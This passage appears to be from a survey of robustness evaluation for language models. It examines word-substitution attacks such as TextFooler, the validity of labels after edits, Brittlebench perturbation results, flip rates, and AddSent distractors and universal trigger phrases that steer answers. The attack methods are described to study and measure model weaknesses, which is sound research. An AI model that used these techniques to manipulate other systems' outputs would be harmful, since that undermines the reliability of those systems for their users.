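5. **Stop at a failure.** If any version changes the model's answer, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word.

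The search runs without anyone reading the text at any step. In one review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and an older neural network changed its classification. On one set of film reviews, the search cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per review.

According to Thorne and Vlachos, automation adds scale and variety but also introduces accidental label changes and bad grammar, which people must then find. They cite an error analysis of one paraphrasing program in which 18% to 22% of the outputs were not paraphrases. When a program generates whole new sentences, people have to label every result. Typos are an exception, because a program can produce any number of them and one wrong letter rarely changes the meaning, as long as the program leaves digits alone.

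For a contest on FEVER, Thorne and Vlachos designed a score that penalizes teams for submitting claims that human checkers reject. A team's score is the systems' average error rate on its accepted claims, multiplied by the share of its submitted claims that the checkers accept. If systems fail on 60% of a team's accepted claims and the checkers accept 70% of what it submitted, the team scores 0.42.

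### What people found when they read the edited texts

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label 100 edited film reviews and 100 edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from another. The label matched that of the original for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. Jin and colleagues also explain how an edit can change the correct label. "A kid with red hat is running" supports "a kid is running", but if the program swaps "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows from the first. A model that changes its answer is then correct, but the change is still counted as a successful attack.

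In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether edits made by TextFooler and an older method, GeneticAttack, preserved the original meaning. They took 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset, and asked ten crowd workers per edit whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers consider the minimum for preserving meaning. An automatic grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the edited texts.

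Jin and colleagues' judges had given TextFooler a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews. Morris and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. The 92% for labels is easier to reconcile with the lower ratings, since an edit can change a review's meaning and still leave it negative.

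Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the altered text kept its original meaning, and added the grammar checker as a filter. The attack's success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on five datasets. On film reviews, it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

The stricter thresholds removed many bad edits but also some good ones, so only part of the drop reflects invalid cases. Among ten randomly chosen attacks printed in the paper, one changes a story "powerful enough" to hold the audience into one "pompous enough", and BERT is arguably right to call the new version negative. Another changes "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly changes the verdict, yet the strict version of the attack lost that case too.

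Loose constraints had also distorted the comparison between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but that advantage came from accepting worse edits. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones.

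In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out that an attack that does not have to preserve the label can beat any sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful". They argue that only people can judge whether an attack has preserved the label. From their crowd study of three attacks, they concluded that the methods partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, especially in short restaurant reviews.

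*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these collections, with 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve attack programs on three language models of the BERT generation. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 edited texts, and the median rating decided the label. The original label held for about 51% of the sentiment examples and 81% of the examples of abusive language. In one case where it did not hold, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which counted as a success because the model switched from negative to positive.

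The gap between the two tasks may arise because a single adjective often carries the sentiment of a short review, while an abusive comment may stay abusive after one word changes. Asthana and colleagues also counted a label as lost when the median rating fell at the middle of the scale, unless the original text was neutral, so the 49% figure for lost sentiment labels includes texts that had only become unclear.

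People do not always agree with a dataset's labels, so some of the disagreement would have arisen without any edit. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to classify film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some unedited and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the unedited reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones.

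The drop between those two figures gives an estimate of how many edits invalidated the original label, assuming people read edited texts as accurately as originals. If every invalid edit clearly reverses the sentiment, about 22% of the edits must be invalid. If every invalid edit instead leaves the text so unclear that readers guess, about 44% must be.

For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to fill in replacement words, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Such language models choose words that fit the sentence, and "good" and "bad" fit equally well in most reviews. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for the unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether people still gave the original label.

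Automatic scores can miss edits that change a text's meaning. In the 2024 CheckThat! contest, teams edited texts to make misinformation classifiers change their verdicts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team's entry received automatic scores for meaning preservation between 0.68 and 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1, but manual review found that only 11% of the edited texts preserved the meaning.

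The two figures are in different units, since one is an average degree of similarity and the other is a share of texts. The scoring program also splits a long text into sentences and averages their scores. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1, while the sixth now means the opposite and scores 0.1, the text still gets 0.85. Lewoniewski and colleagues read a sample of individual changes and found that about half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter negated the original, and only about 15% fully kept the meaning.

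### When the similarity checker makes the mistake

An attack like TextFooler uses two models, either of which can be wrong. These are the model under test, F, and a similarity checker, S, with a threshold ε. The attack counts an edited version x* of a text x as a success if F(x*) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x*) ≥ ε. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, separates two cases that meet these conditions. In a first-order adversarial example, S correctly accepts an edit that preserves the meaning, and F is wrong to change its answer. In a second-order adversarial example, S wrongly accepts an edit that changes the meaning, regardless of what F does.

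In one of Morris's examples, the sentence "Two bearded men sit side by side" supports a second sentence, "Two men are sitting down". An edit changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model under test correctly changes its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". But the similarity checker still passes the edit, so the usual procedure would record the model's answer as an error.

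To measure how easily such cases arise, Morris attacked two checkers by replacing at least three words with antonyms and looking for texts that the checker still accepted. At any threshold, ordinary attacks on classifiers found first-order examples more than twice as often as this attack found second-order ones. That is mildly reassuring about the checkers, but the two counts come from different searches, so they do not give the share of second-order cases among an ordinary attack's successes. No one read the supposed first-order examples to confirm that the checker was right about them.

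That share is likely to be high, because the search favours invalid edits. Suppose 1,000 edits pass the similarity check and 50 of them change the gold answer. A good model correctly changes its answer on 45 of those 50, and wrongly changes it on 5% of the other 950, or about 48. The attack records 93 successes, and the model was right in nearly half of them. A better model might wrongly change its answer on only 1% of the valid edits. The attack would then record about 55 successes, and the model would be right in 45 of them. So even when only 5% of the edits that pass the check are invalid, they can make up a large share of a test built from the successes, and that share grows as models improve.

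### How researchers checked validity in 2026

Several benchmarks from 2026 check each edited item, or a sample of items, before relying on the gold answer. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has two outside models answer each edited item without seeing the gold answer, and the item passes only if both give that answer. Its 10,093 edits were made by attacking Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing free text. At least one edit succeeded on 69.7% of the items that Jev had originally answered correctly. The figure fell to 36.6% when only edits that passed the check counted. For five other models given the same edits, it fell from 39–52% to 12–23%.

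Blind re-answering can throw out a valid item if the edit misleads either outside model, and these are the hard items that a test should keep. It can also let an invalid item through if both outside models make the old-answer error. Lan and colleagues therefore add two more steps for the text edits in their final set. Another model compares the original and edited requests and rejects any edit that changes a fact, even if it doesn't change the answer. A person then makes the final decision on every edit.

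A label-changing edit needs different checks, because its makers must show that the answer really moved. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, use such edits to study models that grade other models' answers. A language model rewrites source passages so that they support a false answer. In one case, the passages reported that a basketball league's attendance rose by 48%, and the edit changed this to 35%. Each edit must then pass five gates:

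- The edit is of the declared type, such as a changed number.
- The edited claim matters to the question, so that changing it changes the answer.
- The rest of the text is consistent with the new claim.
- The original answer no longer appears anywhere.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

In the bridge item, changing 1940 to 1941 fails the second gate because the question is not about the tunnel. Changing 1932 to 1937 passes, unless the passage later mentions the bridge's tenth anniversary in 1942, which would contradict the new date and let a reader work out the old one. Of 300 edits that Selvam and Ghosh selected, 275 passed all five gates. A language model applied the gates, with some help from a program that searched for traces of the old answer, so this result still depends on a model's judgement.

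Other researchers have people check at least a sample of the test cases. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score each step in a mathematical argument, using edits that should not affect whether the argument is correct. Three graduate researchers checked 500 edited arguments without knowing the type of edit or the models' scores. They found 1.1% invalid when the edit added confident phrases such as "clearly", 3.6% when it added redundant steps, and 11.3% when it reordered steps. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

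High agreement makes careless labelling unlikely, though annotators can make the same mistake. The check covered only a sample of nearly 5,000 arguments. If the sample contained equal numbers of each edit type, its average invalid rate was about 5%, and a similar share of the unchecked arguments is probably invalid.

The *perturber* catalogue describes all its edits as semantics-preserving. A language model judged whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same. Formatting changes scored 1.00, and word-level changes such as typos and synonyms scored 0.74. All the edits intended for ordinary testing averaged 0.67, compared with 0.15 for a control group of edits that do change the content. A second measure, the share of characters changed, guards against a judge that approves pairs only because they look almost identical.

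Measuring each type of edit separately is more useful than making a single claim about the whole catalogue, but a low score does not mean that the gold answer changed. Some edits add an emotional plea before the question, which changes the message but not the answer. The judge also makes mistakes. It accepted "What is the capital of France" and a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent.

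### What wrong gold answers do to a score

Suppose a label-preserving test has 100 items, but the edit changed the correct answer in 20 of them. The answer key is wrong for those 20, so a reader who answers all 100 correctly scores 80%.

If 20 of the 100 edits in a label-changing test leave the correct answer unchanged, the perfect reader again scores 80%. It correctly keeps the original answer on those 20, but each is counted as an old-answer error.

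Both tests have the same maximum score, but they reward opposite faults. The table assumes that every question has two possible answers and that each reader answered all the original questions correctly.

| Reader | Label-preserving test, 20% of gold answers wrong | Label-changing test, 20% of gold answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 80% | 80% |
| Always keeps the original answer | 100% | 0% |
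| Always changes its answer | 0% | 100% |

A model that ignores every edit beats the perfect reader by 20 points on the first test, and a model that changes its answer after any edit does the same on the second. A score above the perfect reader's is therefore a warning sign, because a model that gets 85% on either test must have given a wrong answer to at least five of the mislabelled items.

For less extreme models, the expected score is

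(1 − e) · a + e · b,

where e is the share of items with a wrong gold answer, a is the model's accuracy on the valid items, and b is how often it gives the stated but wrong answer on the others. A model that is truly right 90% of the time on a two-answer task has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. With e = 0.2, it scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. Someone who took the answer key at face value would think that it fails on more than a quarter of the items, when it fails on a tenth.

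A perfect reader scores even lower when the test requires correct answers on both kinds of edit. Suppose each original has one edited version of each kind, 20% of the gold answers are wrong for each kind, and the errors are independent. A perfect reader would then be marked right on both versions for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items.

### Cases selected because a model failed on them

Even if every gold answer is correct, a set of only successful attacks cannot show how often a model fails. Suppose one model fails on 100 of 10,000 valid edits and another fails on 3,000. If the researchers keep only the failures, each model scores 0% on its own set, although the second fails thirty times as often. The researchers can't calculate either failure rate from these sets because they discarded the edits that the models handled correctly.

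Testing a different model on cases selected because they fooled one model does not show how often such edits cause errors. Jin and colleagues tested BERT on edited film reviews that had all fooled an older network, and it classified 87.9% of them correctly, close to its usual accuracy. A low score on such a set may mean that a model is fragile, or only that it resembles the model used to select the cases.

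Lan and colleagues favoured edits that had fooled several of six models, then tested 24 other models on the selected set. All 24 made errors, which is good evidence that the weaknesses are not limited to the original six. But edits that have fooled several models are more likely than ordinary edits to fool another, so the error rates on this set are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary inputs.

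An attack success rate is a share of all the items that the attack tried. It measures how often a search finds a failure, so it depends on how many edits the program tries and how it chooses them. If each edit has a 10% chance of fooling a model and the chances are independent, trying eight edits per item will produce at least one failure on 57% of the items. Choosing the edits well raises the rate further. Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5% by replacing the most important words, but only to 68.3% by replacing the same share of words chosen at random.

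The result of a search is still the relevant figure for a determined attacker, and one valid failure refutes a claim that a model never fails on a certain kind of edit. To estimate how often a model will fail on ordinary text, researchers have to use the kinds of edits that users make, choose them before running the model, and count every valid edit, including those that didn't change the model's output.

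## Experiments with typos, word changes and paraphrases that keep the answer

Researchers can measure a proper failure rate by applying the same rewriting rule to every question in a test and counting both the answers that stay the same and those that become wrong. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that finds such rules, listed as SEARs in the survey's table. The program paraphrases questions by translating them into French or Portuguese and back, and keeps any paraphrase that changes a model's answer. It derives search-and-replace rules from the differences between the questions and these paraphrases, and drops rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. A person then checks the rules that cause the most errors.

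BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network from 2016, lost 1% of its correct answers when "What is" was contracted to "What's", and 3% when the question mark was doubled. It answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but with "more than 1,050,000" when a second question mark was added. Each of these rewording rules did little harm alone, but four rules together made a second model, which answers questions about pictures, lose more than 10% of its correct answers. A program picked the rules because they caused errors, so random rewordings would probably cause fewer.

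In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) first made paraphrases without using the models they tested. A program reworded SQuAD questions, and they kept 1,062 that two crowd workers both accepted as equivalent. BERT's score fell from 90.8 to 87.6 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlap with the gold answer. They then wrote 56 paraphrases by hand to exploit a known shortcut, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. For example, they reworded a question about the year Doctor Who began being shown in HDTV (2009) as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The model answered 1963, because the passage also reports that episodes "have been televised since 1963". On these 56 questions, BERT's score fell much further, from 89.3 to 63.2.

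### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, which a team mostly at Meta released in March 2026 and revised in October, repeats this kind of test on newer models. It uses six multiple-choice tests: MMLU (about 14,000 questions on 57 academic and professional subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The models are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The edits fall into four groups:

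- Word-level edits add typos, delete common words such as "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the words, the sentence structure, or whatever the model likes.

At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, which makes the text much worse than most people's typing.

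To check the gold answers, a GPT-5 judge read 2,400 items with the four riskiest word-level edits and rated 99.8% as keeping all the information needed. The five failures came from edits such as splitting "greater than". Three experts also labelled a sample and agreed with the judge on 94% of it. Since the judge accepted almost everything, most of the disagreements must be over edits that the experts rejected, so the share of damaged questions could be nearer 6% than 0.2%. Some of the performance loss on word-level edits may therefore come from damaged questions rather than from the models.

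The table gives the loss in percentage points for each group, averaged over the six tests, when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
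| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the worst edit in its group. Claude's 6.49 comes from runs of extra spaces, whereas typos lowered its score by 4.28 points and the six word-level edits lowered it by 3.2 on average. Its 1.87 for padding comes from quotation marks. Added spaces and line breaks raised its score, so padding did not lower it on average. Reporting the worst edit also makes a large loss more likely for the word-level group, which has six edits while the others have three.

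GPT-5's results are odd. Every edit outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. This includes adding spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered none of the other seven models' scores by more than about 1 point. Because the loss is so similar across edits, it may come partly from the way the original questions happened to be run. The loss also varies a great deal between tests, and the 95% interval for the paraphrase figure runs from 0.7 to 12.4.

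The small losses on paraphrases may make the models look more robust than they are. *Brittlebench* points out that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have a more standard style than the original questions, which could make the paraphrases easier. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models.

Models can fail in other ways when a task requires them to write out the answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model copied the split words into its code, as in "return numbe r", and the code no longer ran. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 5 points from padding and gained almost 12 from augmentation.

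A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These changes were often small, since one swap between neighbours is enough to count. The rank correlation better shows how much the order changed. It is 1 for an unchanged order and 0.94 when two neighbours among six swap places. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps, while line breaks gave 0.63, a much larger change. Some swaps would happen anyway, since the two 70B Llama models start less than two points apart.

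The set-up in *Brittlebench* probably lowers the commercial models' scores. The paper describes asking for the answer letter, although the prompt it prints allows some reasoning first, and it ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible. On the unedited questions, Qwen3-32B scored 82%, Claude Opus 4.5 79% and GPT-5 74%, whereas both commercial models usually outscore Qwen3-32B.

In a further experiment, three word-level edits lowered Claude's score by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step before answering and by 2.8 points when it did not, so reasoning helped only slightly. Even without reasoning, Claude scored 92% on the unedited questions, higher than in the earlier experiment. This could be because the further experiment left out questions where a program could not extract an answer from the reply, or because it pooled all the questions instead of averaging over tests. If leaving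 out those questions raised the score, some of the points in the table were lost to unreadable replies rather than wrong answers.

### Separating hard questions from fragile answers

A model can get a question wrong because it is hard, or because of the way it happens to be written. *Brittlebench* separates the two by running every version of every item and recording Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With D for the item and P for the version, the variance of Y splits into two parts:

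Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is the variance, across items, of each item's average result over its versions. The second is the variance within each item, averaged over the items. The following invented example has four items and four versions.

| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
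| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The averages 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.125. The variances within the items are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which also average 0.125. The two add up to 0.25, the variance of all sixteen entries. The brittleness score is the average within-item variance divided by the total, here 50%. Items A and B add nothing to the within-item variance because the model always gets A right and B wrong.

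The score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial models. Edits accounted for more variance than item difficulty did on MMLU and GPQA, but less on the other four tests.

A very good model can have a high brittleness percentage. If a model gave fifteen right answers in the table and one wrong one, its brittleness would be 80%, because there would be little other variance to compare with. *Brittlebench* attributes the figures for MMLU and GPQA to models having nearly mastered those tests.

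The second part also includes random variation, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The study ran each version only once, so it treats the edits' share as an upper limit. Harsher typos would also raise the share, so it is useful for comparing models on the same set of edits but is not a fixed property of any model.

### Words matter more than word order

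*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models. In the lexical version, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the syntactic version, it kept the words and changed the structure, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points on average and the restructuring by 1.64. The gap was narrower on SQuAD (drops of 3.38 and 2.72 F1 points) and on a test of clinical advice scored out of 50 (drops of 1.25 and 0.54).

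The synonym result is hard to reconcile with *Brittlebench*, where changing the words of the question lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average score over six tests by 0.8 points. In the 23-model comparison, the same model lost 9.3 points on MMLU. The difference most likely comes from the edits themselves. In the example that Kostić and colleagues print, the question is about Abraham Maslow and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". The edit changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", although the instructions were to leave technical terms alone. A psychology student might well hesitate over the new wording. They report no human check of the rewrites, so readers can't tell how much of the 7.72 points comes from questions that had become harder or unclear.

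The same doubt applies to the finding that larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss). A spoiled question can't lower the score of a model that would have missed it anyway. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 13% before and after, while GPT-OSS-120b started at 86% and lost almost 10 points. The larger models lost less on the other two tests.

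The MMLU rankings hardly changed despite these losses. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation with a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for restructuring, because most models' scores fell by similar amounts. On SQuAD and the clinical test, it was between 0.87 and 0.93.

Noise inside words has a clearer effect, at least on some tests. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typos, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested twelve open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell as the share of misspelled words rose. The largest loss from typos was 10.6 points, for Phi-3.5-mini. On GPQA they found no clear trend. They attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, which amounts to saying that small models guess many of the answers, and typos don't make guesses less accurate.

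Kodavali and Singh also created their edited tests three times with different random choices, and the MMLU scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1 point. If *Brittlebench* scores vary by a similar amount, most of its paraphrase losses are too small to distinguish from zero.

In the three studies, misspelling, splitting or replacing words generally lowered performance more than rearranging the sentence around them. Padding was the main exception, since it hurt three of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* more than any word-level edit did. Typos may do harm partly because language models read text in chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, but its misspelling may be split into several unrelated fragments. This doesn't explain why synonyms also lower performance, since they are ordinary words.

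### When accuracy stays the same but the answers change

In the invented table above, typos change the answer to item C from right to wrong and the answer to item D from wrong to right. Accuracy is 50% in every column, so someone who compared only the averages would miss both changes.

The change in accuracy is the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong, while the flip rate is the share of all answers that change. If an edit turns 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is at least 10%. It is higher if the model also replaces some wrong answers with different wrong ones. Claude's loss of 0.38 points on paraphrases could therefore mean that hardly any answers changed, or that many changed and mostly cancelled out.

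Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found such cancelling in logic problems. Their edits change a problem's meaning but keep its gold answer. A program translates the problem into symbols and changes one operator, so that "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes "to the left". A solver then recomputes the answer, and only edits that leave it unchanged are kept. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrites the sentence to match the new operator.

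On FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, one such edit moved the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B only from 81.2% to 82.1%, even though the model's answers to 16% of the edited problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These percentages are consistent with a set of 117 problems, 68 of them edited, in which case the model gained six correct answers and lost five.

Thatikonda and colleagues calculate their flip rate as

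(repaired + broken) / all edited items,

which leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so it is a minimum for the share of answers that differ. The models were small, with 27 billion parameters at most, and 68 problems are not many. Nor is the instability inevitable. On a set of ordering puzzles, the same model with extra computation at answering time had no flips at all between the original problems and versions with three edits.

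A flip rate also needs a baseline. If a model changes 8% of its answers when it gets the identical question twice, a flip rate of 10% after a paraphrase is weak evidence that the paraphrase affected its answers.

### Does a loss on paraphrases mean memorized wording?

A model that saw a test question in training may recognize the wording and recall the answer. If it does, rewording the question should lower its accuracy. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested this with six models and 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a second version that referred to things indirectly, as in calling Paris "the capital on the Seine". Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, which they interpreted as a sign of memorized text.

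These results are unreliable. The average drop in score on indirect versions is 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, though the two figures should nearly match because they cover the same answers and the subjects had about equal numbers of questions. GPT-4o did 9 points better on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in reading the model's replies is a more likely cause than the unusual form of memory Reddy and Karmakar propose, because in a separate task DeepSeek-R1 never supplied the exact missing word, while the other five models did so at least half the time.

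The link between a subject's loss and how common its questions are online is also weaker than it first appears. Law and ethics had the largest losses, which the paper connects with how often such questions appear on the web, but its evidence comes from neighbouring subjects such as accounting and philosophy. By broad category, science and mathematics had the most questions online, and the loss in mathematics was only 5 points.

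Better numbers would not be enough to support the inference, because scores can drop on reworded questions for several reasons. The rewording may have changed the correct answer, and the study reports no human check. An indirect reference also makes a question harder, even for people, because the reader must first work out what it refers to. Or the model may perform worse on less common phrasing, whether or not it was trained on the question.

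To separate memory from the other causes, researchers could write new questions of similar difficulty after a model's training had ended and reword them by the same method. The model could not have memorized the original wording of these questions. If rewording lowered the score by 7 points on the old questions and 1 point on the new ones, that would be good evidence that memorized wording explains the loss. A 7-point loss on both sets would count against that explanation.

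Steady accuracy on paraphrased questions also doesn't rule out memorization. A model may have memorized the fact that a question asks for, or enough about the question to recognize it in other words.

### Stability without reading

A model that answers "A" to every question gets the best possible flip rate and brittleness score, 0 on both, but its accuracy of about 25% on a test with four options reveals the problem. A model that has memorized the right answers and ignores the text, as in the bridge example, is harder to detect because it is both accurate and stable.

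For example, a model that picks "Hierarchy of needs" because it sees the name Maslow can ignore the rest of the question and still be right, however many typos and changes of structure the rest contains. This can happen even with the logic problems, because the solver accepts only reversed clues that do not affect the answer. A model that overlooks the reversal therefore gets the same answer as one that follows it.

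## Experiments with added sentences and paragraphs that keep the answer

Unlike typos and paraphrases, an added sentence such as "The ferry terminal opened in 1951" does not change the words a model needs for its answer. But the model must now work out which sentences bear on the question.

### How Jia and Liang build a distractor

Jia and Liang designed AddSent in 2017 for SQuAD, where every answer is a phrase from the passage. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

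1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so a sentence built from the new question should not answer the old one.
2. **Invent a fake answer.** The program assigns the real answer to one of 26 types and takes the stock fake answer for that type, in this case "Central Park".
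3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 hand-written rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people fix it.** Five crowd workers each correct the sentence. Three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.
5. **Append it.** The program adds each surviving version to the end of the passage, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer.

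On 1,000 SQuAD questions, sixteen models of the time averaged an F1 score of 75.4 on the original passages and 36.4 with the distractor. The second figure is a worst case because it uses, for each question, the sentence that lowered the model's score most out of as many as five. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence chosen at random, the average was 46.6, which is still about three quarters of the loss. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence. Nearly all the distractors were valid, since Jia and Liang checked 100 cases where a model failed and found only one sentence that could pass as an answer to the question.

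### Why these errors count as overstability

When a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When people answered wrongly, their answer came from that sentence only 27.3% of the time, and most of their errors were ordinary mistakes. This supports Jia and Liang's diagnosis that the models were overstable, meaning that they could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it.

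One model was also more robust on short questions. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it began to get wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word, so the distractor for a short question keeps less of the original wording and looks less like an answer.

A label-preserving edit can expose overstability, so researchers cannot identify a model's fault from the type of edit alone. They have to look at the wrong answer the model gave.

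In another version of the attack, a program searched for ten common English words to append, without drawing on the question. The resulting gibberish still lowered the average F1 of four models from about 76 to 46. Resemblance does not explain this drop, since the added words hardly resemble an answer to any question. It looks more like oversensitivity.

Training on distractors can improve a model's score without fixing the underlying fault. After Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on AddSent sentences, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the distractor at the start of the passage and used new fake answers, it scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers used in training. Such a model would also ignore a correction at the end of the bridge passage, and no label-preserving test would detect that error.

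Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed these clues. Their method, AddSentDiverse, also adds sentences semi-automatically, but it puts the distractor at a random position and draws fake answers from the whole dataset. A stronger model trained on ordinary AddSent sentences scored 79.6 with the distractor at the end and 52.0 with it at the start. After training on AddSentDiverse, it scored 77.0 and 77.5, respectively.

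### Whole documents, trigger phrases and answer options

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, used a method they call AddDoc to add whole documents automatically. They used HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten documents and is supposed to require two of them. One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by an organization called the IFFHS. A reader should first identify the father and then look up his award, World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one document mentions such a vote, so a model can skip the first step. Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts of this kind in 26 of the 50 two-step questions they sampled.

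AddDoc copies the document that contains the answer, replaces the answer with a similar one, such as World's Best Defender, and changes the names so that the copy is about someone else. The share of answers that exactly matched the gold answer fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. For a version of the model also trained to mark the supporting sentences, the share fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%. Each new document replaced an irrelevant one, so the number of documents stayed the same and extra length is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

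Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for one phrase that would work on every passage. Their program fixes a target answer, such as "new york", and repeatedly swaps the words around it for ones that make BiDAF more likely to choose the target. With the finished phrase at the start of the passage, BiDAF gave the target answer to 47% of "where" questions and 32% of "why" questions. (The 72% for "why" questions that Ho and colleagues cite comes from a different model and a shortened phrase.) When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to the word "where", the attack worked every time. BiDAF evidently selected any phrase that suited the question word, unless the rest of the question led to a different answer.

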